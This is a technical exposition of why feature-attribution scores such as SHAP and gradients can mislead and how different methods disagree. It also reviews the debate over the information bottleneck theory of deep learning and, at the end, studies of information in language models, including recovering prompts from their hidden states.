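The theorem is a worst-case result about continuous features, and for SHAP it covers only the version that fills in missing features without regard to those present. It proves that a rich class of models contains misleading pairs, but not that training often produces them. The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice, though they cannot show how common it is in deployed models.

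If the model is known to be simple, the scores can be perfectly informative. For a linear model with weight wⱼ on feature j, and independent features, the SHAP score is wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ). Dividing the score by the feature's difference from its mean gives the weight, which determines the effect of any change in the feature. This fails even for some slightly more complicated models. If the output is x² and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the score is x² − ⅓ and the slope is 2x. Their signs disagree for half of all inputs, so the sign of the score doesn't help predict the sign of the slope.

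Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify a random sample of other inputs more than the prediction alone does. By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative when slope and curvature are limited tightly enough. Users cannot tell from the scores which case applies, so they need to know something else about the model.

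The paper on explanation cards proposes supplying that information along with the scores. In one example, a model predicted heart disease, and the SHAP score for age rose with age in a group of similar patients. A doctor would naturally take this to mean that older patients had a higher predicted risk. But when Günther and colleagues varied one patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell as age rose. The plot of age scores misses this because a change in age can also change the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. In an additive model, the plot would match the change in prediction exactly. The proposed card shows the range of changes in the prediction when age is varied for each of the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor should not use the scores to judge the effect of age.

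A developer may use feature scores only to find suspicious features to check, such as the photographer's tag in the horse pictures, and not to predict what would happen if a feature changed. The theorem does not rule out this use. Günther and colleagues likewise think uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging and exploratory analysis, but are a greater problem in legal or safety-critical settings.

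Feature scores can also mislead scientists who want to learn about the data. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise and a second records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so SHAP gives both sensors a score. These scores describe the model correctly, but the second sensor's reading is statistically unrelated to the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to variables like the second sensor.

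The scores do not reliably identify the features that determine a prediction either. An OR model outputs 1 if either feature is 1. For the input (1, 0), the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. But if all four possible inputs are equally common in the data, the second feature still gets a score of −⅛, because fixing it at 0 lowers the average output when the first feature is missing. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that in some models an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

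### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and almost none expected the numbers to match.

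The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

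On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches of each image, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001. Methods that work in similar ways may agree because they share faults, so the agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is not evidence that they are right.

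Disagreement also doesn't prove that one of the methods is wrong. At 5, the gradient of model B is −½, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives +½. Both are correct, because the gradient describes a small step from the input, while integrated gradients describes the whole change from the baseline to the input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats several of these methods as ways of fitting a simple model to the network, which differ in the altered inputs they try to fit. Changing the settings of a single method can cause similar disagreement, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes in a study of flood detection from radar images. The impossibility theorem is about what anyone can infer from a single method's scores, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as proof that methods must disagree.

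Data scientists rarely have a principled way to choose between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the conflict. In the more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% of the 34 respondents had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques. Across all kinds of explanation, 52.9% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because it was backed by rigorous research. About three-quarters still found the explanations at least moderately helpful. A developer who wants to hide what a model does can build it so that methods such as LIME and SHAP give misleading scores.

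Scores from one method can also vary between models that perform equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP scores for pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of cases the models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. An auditor checking for sex discrimination might therefore flag one model and clear another that made the same decision. Even retraining the same design can change the scores. *Signal or noise?* found an average correlation of just 0.52 between the attribution maps of heart-trace classifiers that differed only in their random starting point.

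Some of this variation is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. It proposes averaging the scores over many models and accepting ties between features that carry the same information.

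## The information bottleneck: does training compress the input?

According to the information bottleneck theory, a network works well on new data because its layers learn during training to discard information about the input that the task does not require. A 2017 experiment seemed to show this happening in a small network. In later tests, the result depended heavily on the type of network and on how researchers measured the information.

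### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, take each of their four combinations with probability ¼, the entropy of the pair is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. The output Y = x₁ AND x₂ is 1 only a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. This is less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss because always guessing 0 would be right three-quarters of the time.

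Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Knowing both inputs settles the value of AND, so the pair carries the full 0.81 bits about it. Knowing x₁ alone settles it only when x₁ is 0. When x₁ is 1, AND is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the remaining uncertainty averages ½ bit and x₁ carries 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so AND also carries 0.31 bits about x₁.

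The data processing inequality is the rule that processing cannot add information. If a network computes layer T₁ from the input X, and layer T₂ from T₁ alone, then I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂), and likewise I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) for the target Y.

The counting network from the first section, which computes exclusive-or, loses information in this way. Its hidden layer produces the activations (0, 0) when neither input is 1, (1, 0) when one of them is, and (2, 1) when both are. These have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the layer holds 1.5 of the input's 2 bits. It loses half a bit because it does not distinguish the input (1, 0) from the input (0, 1), but it still holds the full 1 bit about the correct answer.

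### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to decide how much a representation should keep. They looked for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the cost of keeping information about the input, and β sets how much information about the target is worth. For exclusive-or, the best choice depends on β:

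| What T records | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective, β = 2 | Objective, β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The counting network's hidden layer | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Only the correct answer | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is best to record only the answer when β is 2, and nothing when β is ½. T can also be partly random, which allows compromises between these cases. Changing β traces out a curve of the best possible trade-offs.

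The information plane plots each layer as a point, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one. The point moves as training changes the weights. Its position cannot show which algorithm a network uses. For example, the comparing network from the first section computes exclusive-or, as the counting network does, but its hidden layer merges (0, 0) with (1, 1) instead of merging (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both hidden layers hold 1.5 bits about the input and 1 bit about the answer, so they sit at the same point.

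Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that this trade-off is the goal of deep learning. Each layer should keep as much information as possible about the target and as little as possible about the layer before it. They hoped the theory would also explain why networks need several layers and how many are best. They conjectured that layers are best placed just past the points on the curve where the optimal representation changes abruptly.

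Their case for compression was statistical. When researchers estimate I(T;Y) from n examples, the possible error grows in proportion to K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of classes and K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). With two classes and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, a representation that holds 3 bits about the input has a possible error of 8 × 2/100 = 0.16 bits. If it holds 12 bits, the possible error is 82 bits, which makes the estimate useless because the class label has at most 1 bit of entropy. They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on new data.

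This claim is stronger than the mathematics supports. The formula is a worst-case bound, so a large value means that the theory cannot guarantee good performance, though performance may still be good. Tishby and Zaslavsky also saw no reason to think that existing training methods would reach the best trade-off.

### The 2017 experiment

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tested the theory on a task small enough to examine completely. The network received 12 binary inputs, representing 12 points on a sphere, and gave a yes-or-no answer. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible inputs, so a random one has an entropy of 12 bits. Rotating the sphere did not affect the answer, so the inputs fell into 64 groups, and the rule treated all inputs in a group alike. A layer could therefore record only the group, which takes at most 6 bits, without losing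 any information about the answer.

The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2 and used tanh. The researchers trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. In the main experiment they trained 50 networks with different random starting weights, each on a random 85% of the inputs.

To measure the information in a layer, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each activation fell into. A layer of three units has 30³ = 27,000 possible combinations of bins, or cells. A given input always lands in the same cell, so the measured information about the input is the entropy of the distribution of inputs across cells. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 inputs land in different cells, and 1 bit if they divide equally between two.

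During the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the correct answer. Over the next several thousand epochs, their measured information about the input slowly fell. On the information plane, the layers moved up and then to the left. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression. They found it striking because the training procedure did not explicitly reward discarding information.

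Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in training. Early on, different batches mostly pushed the weights in similar directions. After about 350 epochs, the average gradient was small compared with its variation between batches, so the weights moved almost at random. The layers began to lose information about the input at about the same time. They argued that the random movement spreads the weights over all the settings that keep the training error low, and that this leaves the layers with as little information about the input as the task allows.

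Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", which is when a network learns patterns in its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Extra layers also made training faster. With six hidden layers, the output held all the relevant information within 400 epochs, while a network with one hidden layer had not reached that level after 10,000. Because the 50 networks followed similar paths despite having different weights, they warned that attempts to interpret single weights or neurons could be meaningless, which, if true in general, would leave little point in looking for circuits.

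One of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's results complicated the link between compression and generalisation. Networks trained on only 5% of the inputs also compressed, but they lost information about the correct answer while compressing. The researchers blamed this overfitting largely on the compression phase. They also said that the two phases still had to be confirmed on larger problems. For handwritten digits, they had checked only that the gradients became noisy and had not measured the information in the layers.

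### ReLU networks and training without noise

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the original result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. The ReLU network also did well on new data, but the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Only the output layer, which used a function that levels off at both ends like tanh, showed compression.

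The contrast held for larger networks trained on handwritten digits and for other ways of estimating information. It also held for two more activation functions, with modest compression from softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, and none from softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

To test the role of noise, Saxe and colleagues computed each step from the whole training set, which removed the randomness from the updates. Tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and ReLU networks still did not compress. The gradient's variation between examples grew larger than its average in every network they checked, including those that never compressed.

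They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random updates make it uncertain which weights a training run will end with. The information in a layer depends on how uncertain the input remains once the activations of one particular trained network are known. Increasing the uncertainty about the weights does not generally increase the uncertainty about the input.

In linear networks, the information could be calculated exactly by assuming some noise in the hidden layer. A linear "teacher" network with random weights generated training examples, with noise added to its outputs, and a linear "student" network learned from them. The student's information about the input rose during training whether it generalised well or overfitted badly. By contrast, tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs in the original task compressed strongly even though they overfitted. These results show that compression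 is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

A network sometimes has to ignore part of its input to perform well. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear student network 30 relevant inputs and 70 that were pure noise. Its information about the noise inputs rose at first, then fell as its information about the relevant ones grew, and its total information about the input never fell. A network can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant inputs without showing any compression on the information plane.

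### How a single neuron seems to lose information

A single hidden unit is enough to explain the difference between tanh and ReLU. In Saxe and colleagues' example, the input X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit computes h = tanh(wX). They divide the range of h, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. Since X determines the bin, the information the bin gives about X equals the bin's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that h lands in bin i.

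The last bin runs from 14/15 to 1, and tanh(wX) falls in it whenever wX is above 1.68. If w is 1, X itself must be above 1.68, which happens less than 5% of the time. If w is 10, X only has to be above 0.168, which happens 43% of the time. The first bin, near −1, fills up in the same way. Calculating all 30 probabilities gives these results:

| Weight w | Inputs in the two end bins | Binned information |
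|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.64 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 bits |

When w is small, all the activations are close to zero and fall into a few bins in the middle. As w grows, they spread out, and the binned information approaches its maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. As w increases further, they collect in the bins at the two ends, until the bins distinguish little more than whether X was positive or negative, which is 1 bit. A network whose weights grow steadily will therefore appear to go through a fitting phase and then a compression phase.

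With ReLU, the negative half of the inputs always fall in the bin that contains zero. The positive half spread over more fixed-width bins as w grows, so the binned information keeps rising.

Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function. To learn anything more complicated, it has to increase its weights until some units reach the curved or flat parts of tanh. Compression can therefore accompany learning in these networks without helping it. The flat parts are another possible explanation for why training slows down during compression, because units there pass back almost no gradient.

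The result depends on where the bins are. Saxe and colleagues also spaced the bins evenly in wX instead of in tanh(wX), which makes them much narrower where tanh(wX) is near −1 or 1. With these bins, the single neuron's binned information kept rising with w. Most layers of the original tanh network no longer showed any compression, although the network and its training were the same.

### Why the true information does not change

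The neuron's actual information about X does not fall. Tanh is strictly increasing, so anyone who knew h exactly could work out X, however large w was. Information appears to be lost because binning groups together values of h that differ slightly near −1 and 1.

The same is true of a whole tanh network with no randomness. For almost any choice of weights, each of the 4,096 inputs produces a slightly different set of activations in every layer. Someone who knew the exact activations could identify the input, so I(X;T) is always 12 bits. If the inputs can vary continuously, I(X;T) is infinite, because specifying a number exactly can take infinitely many digits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, conclude that estimating this quantity to study training makes no sense, because its value is already known and does not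 depend on the weights.

ReLU is slightly different because it can merge inputs by turning all negative numbers into zero. But even when a network merges inputs, the true information may depend on details that hardly affect the network's behaviour. The counting network's hidden layer holds 1.5 bits because x₁ and x₂ have exactly equal weights. If the weight on x₁ were 1.001, the input (1, 0) would produce the activations (1.001, 0.001), while (0, 1) would still produce (1, 0). The layer would then distinguish all four inputs and hold 2 bits, although no output would change by more than 0.001.

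Finer bins bring the measurement closer to the true value. When Saxe and colleagues treated every number the computer could represent as a separate bin, the measurement stayed at 12 bits for most layers throughout training. It fell only near the very end, in the smallest layers of the tanh network, where the computer had begun to round activations to exactly 1 or −1.

Binned estimates of mutual information can violate the data processing inequality, under which a layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. Schiemer and Ye measured a network in which a layer of 2 units fed a layer of 12, and the wider layer appeared to hold more information about the input throughout training. This is probably because 12 units have far more combinations of bins than 2, so they can keep more inputs apart.

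Estimates that assume added noise have a similar problem with scale. Consider a linear network with one hidden unit, h = w₁X, and output w₂h. If the calculation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to h, the information about X is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²). Setting both weights to 1 gives 0.5 bits, while setting w₁ to 10 and w₂ to 0.1 gives 3.3 bits. The two networks produce identical outputs for every input, so they must generalise equally well. This measure therefore cannot by itself explain how well a network generalises.

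### Compression as clustering

If a network actually contains noise, its information about the input is finite and depends on the weights. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that add a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, both during training and afterwards. If two inputs produce activations that differ by less than the noise, nobody can reliably tell from the activations which input the network received. Tanh networks with noise of standard deviation around 0.01 performed much like ordinary ones and learned similar representations.

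On the 2017 task, the information in these networks did fall over a long stretch of training. Goldfeld and colleagues plotted the activations that each input produced and found that, as the information fell, the activations for inputs with the same correct answer formed tight clusters. The noise blurred the differences within each cluster, so the layer held less information about which input it had received.

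They showed that the same clustering occurs in ordinary networks and that binning detects it. Spread-out inputs occupy many cells, while tightly clustered inputs occupy only a few, so clustering lowers the entropy. The 2017 plots had therefore recorded a real change in the arrangement of the activations, not in their mutual information with the input.

Clustering does not seem to explain why networks generalise either. Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that performed better on new data when training prevented tight clusters. The number of samples their method needs for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer, so they could only track the information in fairly small networks.

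### Adaptive measurements and exact ones

Fixed bins can hide clustering in a ReLU network. The activations often grow much larger during training, so they spread over more bins even if their relative positions stay the same. In a 2019 reply to the critics, Chelombiev and colleagues used estimators that adapted to the activations at each epoch. One set the bin edges so that each bin held an equal share of a layer's activations, and another scaled the assumed noise to the layer's largest activation.

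Chelombiev and colleagues found compression in some ReLU networks, so tanh's flat ends cannot be the only cause. Depending on the random starting weights, the measured information could rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or stay the same. On average, ReLU networks did not compress, but they did when trained with weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights. Compression in the final layer was correlated with better generalisation, but compression in the other layers was not clearly linked to it.

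Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, suggested a reason for the correlation in the final layer, which holds the network's confidence in each class. As the network becomes more confident, its outputs approach 0 or 1 and occupy fewer bins. Geiger reviewed these results along with 19 other studies. Five of the 20 found no compression and nine had mixed results. Six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and Geiger judged the evidence against such a link more convincing than the evidence for it.

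Much of the apparent disagreement came from differences in measurement. Two information planes with the same axis labels plot different quantities if they use different estimators. A fall in measured information usually means that the activations have formed clusters or their whole range has shrunk. An estimator that adjusts its noise to the size of the activations can rule out shrinking, so the compression that Chelombiev and colleagues found this way is probably clustering.

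The fairest tests of the original theory use networks whose information is finite and measurable without artificial bins. Nguyen and Choi studied one on the same task as the 2017 experiment. Each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that depends on its inputs, so they could calculate the information exactly. Information about both the input and the answer rose throughout training. No compression phase appeared, even when they added a term to the loss that rewarded compression. Raj and colleagues used a network whose hidden units output only 1 or −1. Its information about the input fell while the network was still learning the answers, not in a separate later phase.

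Large image networks provide further evidence that generalisation does not need compression. Geiger found that convolutional layers tend to keep every image in the data set distinct throughout training. Researchers have also designed networks whose layers are exactly invertible, so the input can be reconstructed from the activations, and these networks also perform well on new images.

Mathematical results have given the theory some support. *How does information bottleneck help deep learning?* (Kawaguchi et al., 2023) formally relates a representation's information about the input to bounds on generalisation error. Like the argument from 2015, such a bound can show that low information is sufficient for good generalisation under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary, and the invertible networks suggest that it is not. Applying the bound to an ordinary network also raises the earlier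 problem that the true information may be constant or infinite.

### A reformulated theory

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, changed what the theory measures. Their version relies on synergy, the information that inputs provide together but not separately. Exclusive-or is the standard example, since either input alone carries 0 bits about the answer and the pair carries 1 bit. For N inputs they define synergy as

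I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(Xᵢ;Y) + I(X₋ᵢ;Y)]

where Xᵢ is a single input and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Exclusive-or has a synergy of 1 bit. For AND it is 0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19 bits, because each input already carries 0.31 bits by itself. If the answer is just a copy of x₁, the synergy is 0.

Some researchers argue that networks generalise better when they combine inputs synergistically. They measured the synergy between images and the random crops and flips applied to them during training. Across image networks with 20 to 110 layers, this measure had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The networks also differed in depth, so the correlation does not establish that synergy caused the smaller gaps.

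The new objective replaces the penalty on the information that a layer holds about the input with a penalty on the average information that single inputs, and all the inputs but one, carry about a variable that combines the network's predictions with the correct answers. This new measure fell during training for all five activation functions tested, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure fell only for tanh. It also fell in image networks and in some training runs of a language model that classified news headlines.

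These results do not support the claim that layers discard information about the input, because hidden layers do not appear in the new formula. Before weighting by β, the new penalty is 0 bits for a network that computes exclusive-or perfectly and ½ bit for one that copies x₁ perfectly, whatever information their hidden layers keep. Westphal and colleagues also rely mainly on binning, which they defend as a practical way to follow trends, though they report similar results with another estimator.

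### Which of the original claims stand

The claim that there is a fitting phase holds up, because a network cannot classify accurately unless its layers hold enough information about the correct answer. If that information starts low, it has to rise. A plot may still fail to show the rise. One study in Geiger's review reported 97% accuracy on handwritten digits from a network whose last layer seemed to hold about 1 bit about the answer. Naming one of ten digits that accurately takes about 3 bits, so the estimate must have been too low.

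Saxe and colleagues also confirmed the change in the gradients, which they found in every network they examined. But this change does not cause compression, which can occur without any randomness in training and is often absent when the gradients become noisy.

The evidence does not support a general compression phase. Many networks cluster their activations during training, and tanh and weight decay encourage measured compression, but other networks learn equally well without it. There is also no good evidence that compression is why networks generalise. The claims that extra layers speed up compression and that trained layers lie close to the best possible trade-off rest on the same binned measurements. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy add that nobody has rigorously connected those measurements to error on new data.

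The bottleneck objective has been more successful as a training method than as an explanation of training. Engineers can build a network with random representations, so that I(X;T) is finite, and add a penalty on it to the loss. Alemi and colleagues did this in 2017 with the deep variational information bottleneck. Their networks generalised better and were harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input. Researchers have also used information measures in work on language models, including work from 2026.

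## Information in language models: what is kept and what is used

The experiments in the previous section used small networks, partly because binning every activation of a large one takes too much memory. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, used a less demanding estimate of information to apply the bottleneck theory to language models with billions of parameters. They concluded that these models first take in information about text and then discard what does not help to predict it. The meaning of "discard" matters here, because other researchers have recovered whole prompts from a language model's last layer. A model may also hold information that it never uses, and researchers can only find out whether it uses the information by changing its activations.

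### Estimating information from directions

Conklin and colleagues ran each model on 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. Each layer produces a vector (a list of activations) for each token. The estimator scales this vector to length 1, which keeps only its direction. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the vector and each of 100 random directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

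A function called softmax turns the 100 cosines into proportions that add up to 1:

proportion for direction i = exp(cosᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cosⱼ/ε)

The proportions work like soft bins, because each vector counts partly towards several directions instead of entirely towards one. The constant ε controls how soft the bins are. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.016, so ε has to be small, around 0.005, for differences between cosines to noticeably affect the proportions.

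Averaging the proportions over all tokens gives one distribution for the layer, and its entropy measures how widely the vectors spread. The estimator then repeats this for each word type, using only the vectors for "cat", for example. The overall entropy minus the average entropy within word types is the estimated information about the current token. Dividing by the largest possible entropy, log 100, and averaging over layers gives a number between 0 and 1 for the whole model.

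Suppose there are only two reference directions and two equally common words. Vectors for "cat" get the proportions (0.9, 0.1), and vectors for "dog" get (0.1, 0.9). The overall distribution is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit, and each word's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. The true information is 1 bit, because the word can always be identified from its vector. The soft bins blur the vectors much as added noise would, so the estimate depends on how far apart the directions for different words are.

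The estimator ignores the vectors' lengths. Conklin and colleagues defend this choice by citing work suggesting that length mostly reflects how common a word is. The estimator also ignores much of the vectors' direction, since two vectors can have the same cosines with all 100 reference directions and still differ in thousands of other dimensions. Using 50 reference directions instead of 100 changed the estimates but not the overall pattern.

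### Short sequences and the optimality ratio

A language model's input at any position is all the text so far, and most long passages occur only once in a sample. Conklin and colleagues therefore let X be the current token, alone or with the one, two or three tokens before it, and let Y be the same number of tokens after it. Y can include more than the next token because later positions also draw on a token's activations, so training adjusts those activations to help with later predictions.

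Optimality here means the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), where X is the preceding tokens, Y is the following tokens, and Z is the model's vectors. A model with I(X;Z) = 0.10 and I(Y;Z) = 0.06 has an optimality of 0.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that all the information the model keeps about the input helps to predict what comes next.

Longer sequences gave higher ratios. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because the training objective pushes models to represent each token in its context, not only the token itself. Sparse data could produce the same effect. If every sequence in the sample occurred only once, each group would contain a single vector, and both estimates would equal the overall entropy minus the average entropy of one vector. The ratio would then be 1 for any model, even an untrained one. Real samples are less extreme, and Conklin and colleagues treat only their four-token estimates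 as unreliable.

### Two phases of pretraining

Conklin and colleagues mainly studied OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the estimated information about the following tokens first rose quickly. Then, for most of training, the information about the current token slowly fell while the information about the next one held steady. This second phase began at about the point where the model's loss started to level off. With sequences of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the second phase. The researchers suspect this is because preceding and following text are harder to tell apart over longer stretches, so a model can hardly compress one without the other. The two phases also appeared on two other kinds of text and in the 32-billion-parameter version.

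The 1-billion-parameter version went through the first phase but not the second. Its ratio wavered for much of training and slowly got worse. Conklin and colleagues concluded that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data. However, in Pythia, an older family trained on about 300 billion tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion one was still gaining information late in training. The researchers think the larger Pythia model was undertrained, which is plausible, but it means that size alone does not predict whether a model compresses.

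When the estimate falls, vectors for different words point in more similar directions than before, as they would if the model grouped words by what tends to follow them. This resembles the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues found in small networks.

### The straight-line bound

Conklin and colleagues describe trained models as close to optimal compression because the ratio of the information Z holds about Y to the information it holds about X approaches 1. A ratio of 1 is a straight line on the information plane. This line is an upper bound because, by the data processing inequality, a Z that depends only on X cannot hold more information about Y than about X. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the best achievable trade-off may lie below the line.

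Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a report of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A representation that records the coin exactly holds 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y, a ratio of 0.53, even though nothing could predict Y better. A noisier record of the coin can have a slightly higher ratio, but never above 0.64. A low ratio may therefore reflect an unpredictable target rather than a wasteful representation. Text is also partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how far below the line the limit lies for a large language model. Conklin and colleagues could calculate the limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, and otherwise assumed that it follows the line over the range where the models lie.

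Using short sequences causes the opposite problem, because Z then depends on more than X. If every token in a text repeats the one two places earlier, a representation that records only the previous token would predict the next one perfectly, yet it might hold no information about the current token. It would lie above the line, so the line is not a strict limit for short sequences.

### Preference information and benchmark scores

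Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 models with downloadable weights on six benchmarks that test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher (r = −0.38), and so did those with a higher optimality ratio (r = 0.52). Information about the next token had no clear relationship with scores (r = 0.08).

The strongest correlation was with preference information (r = 0.76), an estimate of how much a model's vectors reveal about whether a reply was labelled as preferred or rejected. The estimate used pairs of replies to the same prompt, one with each label. Preference information also predicted how well models followed instructions (r = 0.39), but optimality did not (r = 0.07).

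The researchers point out that the preferred replies were often the more relevant or correct ones. A model that is better at recognising correct answers would probably contain more information about preferences and also score higher on benchmarks, even if neither caused the other. Better training data could also improve both. The researchers reported correlations adjusted for the number of parameters, but models in the same family also share data and training methods, so the 47 models are not independent.

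A better test of whether compression causes ability would change only the compression. *IBNorm* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer by adding a step that squeezes activations towards their average, and reported gains of up to 8.75% over standard methods on language-model benchmarks. But if larger activations always stay larger, the squeeze, like a tanh unit, loses no information in the strict sense. The squeeze also changes the shape of the distribution that later layers receive, which could improve training for other reasons.

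### Recovering the prompt

Language models lose almost no information about a prompt, in the strict sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector. The theorem covers standard text-generating transformers with smooth activation functions, so it doesn't apply to those that use ReLU.

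A network with a single weight illustrates the idea behind the proof. If it computes wx, the inputs 1 and 2 give the same output only when w is exactly 0, which has zero probability for a random starting weight. In a transformer, the distance between the vectors for two prompts is a smooth function of all the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has zero probability of being chosen at random. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that for any two different prompts, some weights give different vectors, so the distance is not zero everywhere. They also showed that gradient descent has zero probability of moving randomly chosen weights into the set where the distance is zero.

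Among about 5 billion pairs of prompts compared in each model, no two prompts had the same vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, so the vectors were further from merging in the last layer than in the first.

One recovery method reconstructs a prompt from the vectors a model computes for its tokens. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the method can work from left to right. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until the model reproduces the recorded vector. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. However, it needs the vectors at every position, and nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from the last token's vector alone.

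Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. At its widest setting, it recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, so storing a model's activations in effect stores the user's text. Most errors involved common function words, whose starting vectors lie close to those of many other tokens.

These results are compatible with those of Conklin and colleagues. If the vectors for two words differ by a tiny angle, the soft estimate counts much of the difference as lost, but an exact search can still distinguish them. The exact information does not change during training, as in the small tanh networks of the previous section, so an exact version of the optimality ratio would not change either.

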